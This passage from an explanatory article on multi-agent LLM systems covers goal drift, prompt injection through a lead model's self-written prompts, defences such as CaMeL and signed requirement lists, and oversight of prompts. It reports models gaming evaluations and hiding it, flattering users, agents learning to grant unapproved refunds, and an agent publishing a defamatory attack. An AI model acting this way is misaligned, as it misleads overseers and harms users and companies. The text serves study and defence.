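In another version of the test, which resembles a job with subtasks, the agent first had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, and its only lapse was failing to sell a few of the old ones in the hardest conditions. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action.

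When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared, so the goal's distance back in the prompt probably wasn't the main cause. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with random strings produced more drift. These results suggest that an agent tends to continue the pattern of its own past replies, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

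Newer models drift less, but another model's drift can still mislead them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. When the same models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. In the hardest version, with a long subtask, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

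These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The result still suggests caution when a cheap model starts a job and a better one takes over. The second model may perform better if it gets the original task and a list of facts instead of the full history of the first model's mistakes.

Drift can favour values such as privacy or security, not just profit or convenience. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke rules in their system prompts more often over time when pressure from their surroundings appealed to such values.

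A fixed chain can weaken a requirement between two slots, just as a lead model can. But a subtask is less likely to replace the original task in a fixed chain, because each template states its own task and usually leaves out the history that a model might imitate.

Distortion is hard to spot in a log because each prompt closely resembles the one before. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift emerges gradually from actions that each seem plausible. Comparing the latest prompt with the first can help reveal changes such as "must" becoming "should consider". A developer can also ask the agent to state its goal. In the 2025 experiments, the stated goals matched the drift scores well, but this test isn't sufficient because several of the models Menon and colleagues studied recognised the right goal and still didn't fully pursue it.

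### Failures across whole systems

Lost and distorted tasks are only some of the ways in which teams of agents fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems and found failure rates from 41 to 86.7 per cent. They sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 types, which form three categories. The examples here apply them to the heating company:

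| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | The worker's task leaves out the customer's deadline |
| Misalignment between agents | One agent finds the boiler's age but doesn't tell the agent that needs it |
| Verification and termination | The system sends a reply before checking the part number |

The overall failure rates don't show how much damage handoffs do, because they also depend on how hard the tasks were, and a single agent can also stop too early or skip a check. A fixed chain can fail in all three ways too, but its designers set the specification and the stopping point, so a mistake in either recurs in every run.

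The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a finer scheme for individual handoffs, with four types of error: data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. The "Eligan" slip, in which GPT-3 mistook a sample name for the essay's author, looks like referential drift.

### Outside text that becomes an instruction

Prompt injection, unlike the failures described so far, involves interference with the user's task. Text from a web page, an email or a file replaces part of the task or adds to it. A database can receive a command and its data separately, so it never runs the data as a command, but a prompt mixes the two.

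A chain limits what injected text can change. If a web page fills a slot, it can mislead the model in that call, and the false output can then fill a later slot. But the next prompt is still $T(y)$, so the web page can influence only the output $y$ and can't change the template $T$ or add a step to the chain.

In pure metaprompting, $y$ is the whole next prompt. Suppose a customer asks for help with choosing a boiler, and a model reads several manufacturers' pages before writing this task for the next call:

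```
Compare these three boilers for a family of four.
The budget is 3,000 euros.
Leave out any model without a ten-year guarantee.
```

The last line might be the customer's wish, or it might come from the web page of a manufacturer that happens to be the only one with such a guarantee. The new prompt doesn't show which, because all three lines are in the lead model's words and in the place where instructions belong. The scaffold may have marked the web page as untrusted in the earlier prompt, but the lead model dropped those marks when it wrote the new one. If the same sentence had appeared inside a quoted web page, the next call might well have ignored it.

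Injected text can also spread from agent to agent, if each one copies it into the messages it sends.

To find a replaced task in a log, a developer has to trace every instruction back to its source. If the customer never mentioned a guarantee, the developer next checks the pages the model read. The log must therefore include those pages as they were at the time, not just the prompts and outputs. The search is shorter in a chain because people wrote all the instructions, so the developer only has to check the text in the slots.

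### Fixing the plan before reading

Narrow permissions limit the damage that an injected instruction can do, but they don't stop it from changing the plan. One defence is to finish the plan before the system reads any untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a system of this kind called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Suppose the user wants to send a customer the cause of a fault, as stated in an engineer's report. The plan might be:

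```
report  = read_file("engineer_report")
cause   = reader("What caused the fault?", report)
send_email(customer_address, cause)
```

Nothing in the report can add a fourth line or change the address, because the plan is already complete, but the report can still make `cause` false. CaMeL therefore also records where each piece of data came from and checks this against security rules before every use of a tool. For example, this could stop the system from emailing an address it found in an untrusted file.

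A model writes the plan for each request, so this is still a form of metaprompting, but the plan then works like a fixed chain. According to the survey, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test while completing a comparable share of tasks. CaMeL suits jobs whose steps are clear from the request. If the engineer's report refers to a second report, the plan above has no step for opening it, and letting the first report add one would weaken the protection.

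A related design locks the user's requirements instead of the steps. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a lead model copied each requirement word for word from the request and added a version that a program could check. The scaffold then signed the list with a secret key that no model received, so any later change would make the signature invalid. Code checked the final decision against the list. If the decision broke a requirement, the system had one chance to correct it and took no action if that failed.

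With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the signed list reduced unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4 to 9.0 per cent. Compared with an ordinary structured handoff, the estimated change in correctly completed tasks was −0.4 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from −14.2 to 13.3, so a considerable drop is possible. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, correct completions fell by 28.7 points.

The signature protects the list only after the lead model has written it. Chen and colleagues therefore added one misleading line before that point. In every unsafe decision that followed, the list was already wrong when the scaffold signed it. They also tested a stricter program that checked the list before signing, by applying it to the recorded runs:

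| Model | Unsafe decisions without the line (%) | With the line (%) | Harmless requests the stricter check refused (%) | Change in correct completions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 37.5 | 45.8 | −8.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1 | 63.9 | 11.1 | −2.8 |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7 | 97.2 | 22.2 | 0.0 |

The stricter check blocked all the unsafe decisions caused by the misleading line. With Qwen3-8B, it also refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Correct completions fell by only 8.3 points, so most of the refused requests would not have led to a correct decision anyway. These results are a best case, because the check's word lists came from the same fixed patterns as the misleading lines. A differently worded attack might get through.

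Plans have the same weakness. CaMeL's planner relies on the user's request being trustworthy, but people often paste emails and documents into their requests. If the planner receives the pasted text, it reads untrusted text before it writes the plan. The scaffold can avoid this by storing pasted material separately and giving the planner only the user's own words, if the user or the program can tell the two apart.

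## What people can check when the model writes the instructions

A person who read a finished plan might notice a line that came from a pasted email. Whether anyone has time to read it depends on when the instructions exist and how many there are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into audits before a model's release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026). Applied to prompts, the same stages give people different things to read:

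| Stage | Prompt chain | Self-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Every template, with test inputs in its slots | The metaprompt, the scaffold's code and prompts from trial runs |
| During a run | The text that fills the slots | Each new prompt, before the scaffold sends it |
| After a run | The output of each step | The outputs and every prompt that led to them |

A chain's developers can read all its instructions before the first customer writes in. The same three templates handle all 5,000 emails, so a mistake in one affects every run and will usually show up in a few dozen tests. When the model writes the prompts, they don't exist until the system runs, and a second run may produce different ones. Reviewing the metaprompt helps, but the model can still write a bad prompt from a good metaprompt. Suzgun and Kalai's lead model sometimes left out information that its metaprompt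 required it to include.

A person could approve every prompt in a job with five worker calls, but not in a job with thousands. In Digi24's Romanian news report *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, a researcher commenting on an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face said that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without other AI systems.

### Reading a sample

Suppose the heating company's system writes 5,000 prompts a week, and 1 in 500 is bad because it instructs a worker to promise a refund that nobody approved. An employee reads 100 prompts chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is bad is

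$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{100} = 1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 0.18$$

The system typically sends about ten bad prompts a week, but in about four weeks out of five the employee finds none of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the employee would have to read about 1,500 prompts. These figures assume that the employee recognises every bad prompt. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding one among 100 prompts falls to just under 10 per cent.

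A clean sample still provides some information. If 3 per cent of all prompts were bad, a random sample of 100 would contain no bad ones only about 5 per cent of the time, so a rate that high is unlikely. But 3 per cent of 5,000 prompts is 150, so even a lower rate could leave many bad ones in a set that size. Reading a random sample is a good way to find common faults, but it often misses rare ones.

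Software can check all 5,000 prompts. A few lines of code can look for a missing rule or an unusual length, and a model can read each prompt in full. Suppose a model flags 8 of the 10 bad prompts and 2 per cent of the good ones. The employee then has about 108 prompts to read, 8 of them bad, whereas a random sample of that size would contain 0.2 bad prompts on average. The model still misses two bad prompts, and because about 100 of the 108 flags are false, the employee may start to dismiss flags too quickly.

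A model can become a worse reviewer when it is given more to read. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The reviewer missed 19 per cent of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI did not report how many records it reviewed or why the result got worse. In other tests, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. AISI warns that related models may miss similar problems, which is a reason to use a reviewer from another company.

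### The argument from plain language

Reading a system's prompts is useful only if they indicate what the system will do. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were early programs in which GPT-4 wrote its own tasks. In April 2023, shortly after their release, Herd argued in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) that such systems could be unusually easy to understand because they "think in English". People give the systems goals in English, and the systems divide and discuss those goals in English, so people can read their plans in a way that nobody can read a plan in a model's weights.

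The lack of memory between calls strengthens this argument. A plan that spans many calls has to pass through prompts or files, and the scaffold can save both. A separate call can also check each plan against written safety requirements before the scaffold carries it out. But Herd did not consider the problem solved, because a system could misinterpret its original goal or lose it among subgoals, and its behaviour would change if it kept learning.

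Stephen Fowler replied in 2023 that plain language was an advantage but could make people too confident, because a model may not interpret a text as they do. Odd strings known as glitch tokens had made some GPT-3 models behave unpredictably, and Fowler suspected that ordinary-looking phrases could have hidden effects too. A few hours of experiments with a simple agent found no such phrases. Ordinary ambiguity is a more familiar problem. One user reported that they asked Auto-GPT to find people who advertised tax avoidance schemes, and that it then tried to report those people to the UK tax authority.

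Fowler also worried that selection could spread misleading text even if neither the developers nor the model intended to deceive anyone. Developers copy the agents that appear to work best, so an agent that slightly overstates its results has an advantage over one that reports them accurately.

The last concern was that dividing an agent into clearly separated parts, which helps people inspect and change it, also makes it easier for the agent to change itself. A model would have great difficulty working out which of its weights to alter, but it could easily rewrite a file that contains its goals.

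### Where written reasoning falls short

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have checked whether this text matches what the models do. In a 2025 experiment that Exame describes, Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39 per cent of the time.

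These figures may make the reasoning look worse than it was. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed on other measures. But Anthropic's researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Such justifications mislead readers, who could still find an explanation useful if it were only incomplete.

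Later models have similar gaps. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five broke the rules in some runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning, though some wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, they both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

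In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to make models more persuasive and rewarded only the outcome. In one version, the prompt defined acceptable and forbidden strategies. Before training, these definitions reduced the use of forbidden strategies by 6.2 per cent for a small Qwen model and 13.8 per cent for a larger one. The benefit faded as training continued, although the definitions were still in the prompt. The model's reasoning correctly identified the forbidden strategies, but its output still used them. A prompt that people have read and approved can therefore lose its effect when the model's weights change.

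In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the frontier models AISI tested, some faster than the institute had expected.

Most of this evidence concerns reasoning, which accompanies an answer and may leave out what influenced it. A self-written prompt differs because it is the input to the next call. A worker that receives nothing else can't depend on an instruction missing from the prompt. The prompt may still not show why the lead model chose that task.

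### What tuned prompts reveal

Biddulph and colleagues (2026) tested the plain-language argument in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They designed three tasks whose scoring had flaws that a model could exploit. For each task, they compared prompts tuned by GEPA with the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning.

In one task, simulated users asked about mistaken or speculative ideas. Records of past conversations showed that some users checked advice with professionals and others followed it blindly, and the score rewarded agreeing with the second group. GEPA produced a prompt with explicit instructions to look up how the user treats advice, reject the idea if the user checks advice, and confirm the idea as true if they don't. The trained models also learned to flatter users, but their reasoning very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently.

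Across all three tasks, most of the prompts that led models to exploit the score frequently were open about the exploit. The reasoning of models that exploited the score at similar rates described it less consistently. Removing the offending instructions reduced the exploitation and generally kept the legitimate improvements. The comparison favoured the prompts, though, because the researchers chose tasks in which a model could exploit the score without reasoning about it.

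The results partly answer Fowler's concern about selection. In another task, the model built chains of linked words and then criticised its own work. A second model read the criticism while grading, so confident answers that admitted no faults scored higher. Selection favoured misleading answers, as Fowler predicted, but the instruction to write them was usually visible in the prompt.

Saved prompts can also show that a system succeeds for an unexpected reason. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents could query whether something was unsafe. Some of GEPA's prompts contained rules for predicting the answer from visible features of the task, so the agents could do well without the query. Success rates alone would not have revealed this, and the rules could fail if those features stopped being good predictors.

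Prompts still don't explain all of a model's behaviour. In an early version of the word task, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any tuning, so the prompt didn't need to mention skipping it. This also weakens the argument from memory, because calls to the same model share weights, and a habit in those weights can recur in every call without any text passing between them. In a few other cases, the researchers' cleaning step removed the main description of an exploit but left lines that indirectly encouraged it.

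Reinforcement learning also scored higher than any tuned prompt on two of the three tasks. The gap narrowed when GEPA used examples from the trained model. This suggests that prompts can be useful even when developers prefer to train the weights, because GEPA can turn part of what a model has learned into text that people can read.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

Biddulph and colleagues deliberately built flaws into their scores. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm that arises while an agent improves itself at ordinary work. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software faults and summarising the strategies it had used. The researchers then put these strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code.

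In a second experiment, a program called AFlow searched for a better coding workflow. It began with one call that wrote an answer. After 20 rounds it had settled on three independent attempts and a further call that combined or chose among them. The table gives percentages of harmful requests. The last column shows the effect of adding a warning to the prompt:

| What changed | Result | Before | After | With a warning |
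|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved strategies | Refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Saved strategies | Carried out | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

Nothing in AFlow's new workflow looked dangerous. The harm came from the last call, which tended to favor the most detailed of the three attempts, and for a harmful request that was often the one that would work. One warning told this call to pay attention to safety. The other told the agent to treat the saved strategies only as references and decide independently. Both warnings helped, but neither restored the original level of safety.

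The first comparison was between an agent with saved strategies and one without any, so part of the drop may be due to the extra text itself, regardless of the lessons in it. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more reliably. Even so, the result supports Fowler's warning that people may misjudge text that looks clear. Someone who read a list of coding strategies would have had little reason to expect it to change how the agent responded to harmful requests.

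A safety problem can also appear suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved consistently until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to its logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. No step required bad intentions, but the company lost money on later refunds.

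In a further test, the researchers wrote 40 histories of this kind themselves and gave them to seven models. The models chose an action against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, but never did so without a history. Adding a note that the memories were only for reference reduced the rate to 51.4 per cent. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so these rates measure how much a bad lesson can matter, not how often agents learn one.

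### Rules for changing prompts

Some people already use agents that edit their own standing instructions. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, stores these instructions as plain text files and loads them into the system prompt. The agent can read, edit and extend any of them, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* lists seven of these files, including those for the agent's identity, tools and long-term memory, and reports that the system updates all of them on its own.

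In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Matplotlib software library, after Matplotlib rejected the agent's code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator called the agent a social experiment and had switched it between several models. The operator also said they couldn't tell which model had added or changed some lines in the agent's files, including "Don't stand down". Without a record of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether a model or the operator wrote those lines.

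If developers save every version of a prompt, along with the date, the author, the model in use and the event that led to the change, they can compare versions and restore an earlier one. Restoring a prompt doesn't reverse what the model did while following the newer version. A company can't easily recover refunds its agent has already paid, and a published article may have spread by the time someone deletes it. The old prompt may also work differently if the model has changed since.

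The model should not be able to change certain instructions. The rules in OpenSkillIndex's *EvoClaw* allow an agent to edit lines marked "MUTABLE" but not those marked "CORE", and require it to alert a person if a core line changes. But these rules are instructions to the agent, so they work only if it follows them. A more reliable method is to keep the core lines in a file that the agent has no permission to edit and have the scaffold copy them into every prompt.

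Even then, text elsewhere in the prompt can weaken a fixed line. Suppose the fixed part contains "Never promise a refund without approval", and the agent adds the lesson "Customers with two failed repairs already have approval." The original rule is unchanged, but it no longer protects the company in those cases. Reviewers therefore have to read the whole prompt, including the parts the agent can edit.

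The scaffold can attach the user's original request to every call in the same way. This prevents the loss of the goal that Herd warned about and lets a worker detect conflicts between its task and the request. However, attaching a 1,000-token request to 5,000 calls adds 5 million tokens. It also gives every worker the customer's details, even one that only needs to look up a part number. If the request is ambiguous, as in the tax example, every worker receives the same ambiguous request.

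Before a new prompt takes effect, a program can run the old and new versions on the same set of cases. The cases should include requests that the system ought to refuse. AFlow selected the workflow that best solved coding problems, so it could not detect that refusals had fallen. The tests should also run before each lasting change, because an agent that passes a scheduled test can learn a bad lesson the next day.

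The tests need to measure behaviour, not the size of an edit, because one line can change a model's behaviour substantially while a long addition may do little, as Wahi notes. Wahi adds that a limit on each edit doesn't limit the total. The same applies to test results. If every update may lower the refusal rate by one percentage point, 20 updates can lower it by 20. Developers should compare a new version with the first approved one as well as with the latest.

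Fixed tests can only find problems that somebody thought to test for. In a research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems, Pope and colleagues (2023) propose sampling many outputs from a model before and after finetuning, grouping them by subject, and looking for groups that come mostly from one version. If 90 per cent of the positive statements about geese came from the new version, the finetuning probably made the model more likely to praise geese. Developers could compare two prompts the same way. The method could reveal changes nobody had predicted, though a person would still have to decide which ones matter.

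A small test can miss rare failures. If all 50 test cases succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. In an OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real Codex sessions examined. The figures don't show that the models behaved better as a result, but they are a reason to keep checking a new prompt after its release.

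Human approval is most practical for changes that last. A bad line in a shared prompt affects every call that uses it, while a bad task for one worker affects only one call. The heating company's employee can't read 5,000 prompts a week, but could read three proposed changes to the agent's standing instructions. The approval rule also has to cover saved memories and workflows, because Shao and colleagues found that both could make an agent less safe. The drawback is that useful lessons have to wait until someone is available to approve them.

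A request for approval should also include the event that prompted the change and examples of outputs that differ under the new version, because the text of a change may not reveal its effects. "Resolve complaints generously" sounds reasonable, but a test might show the agent offering refunds to customers who only asked about opening hours. Without such examples, an approver would probably have accepted AFlow's workflow, since making three attempts and choosing the best is normally a sensible way to write code.
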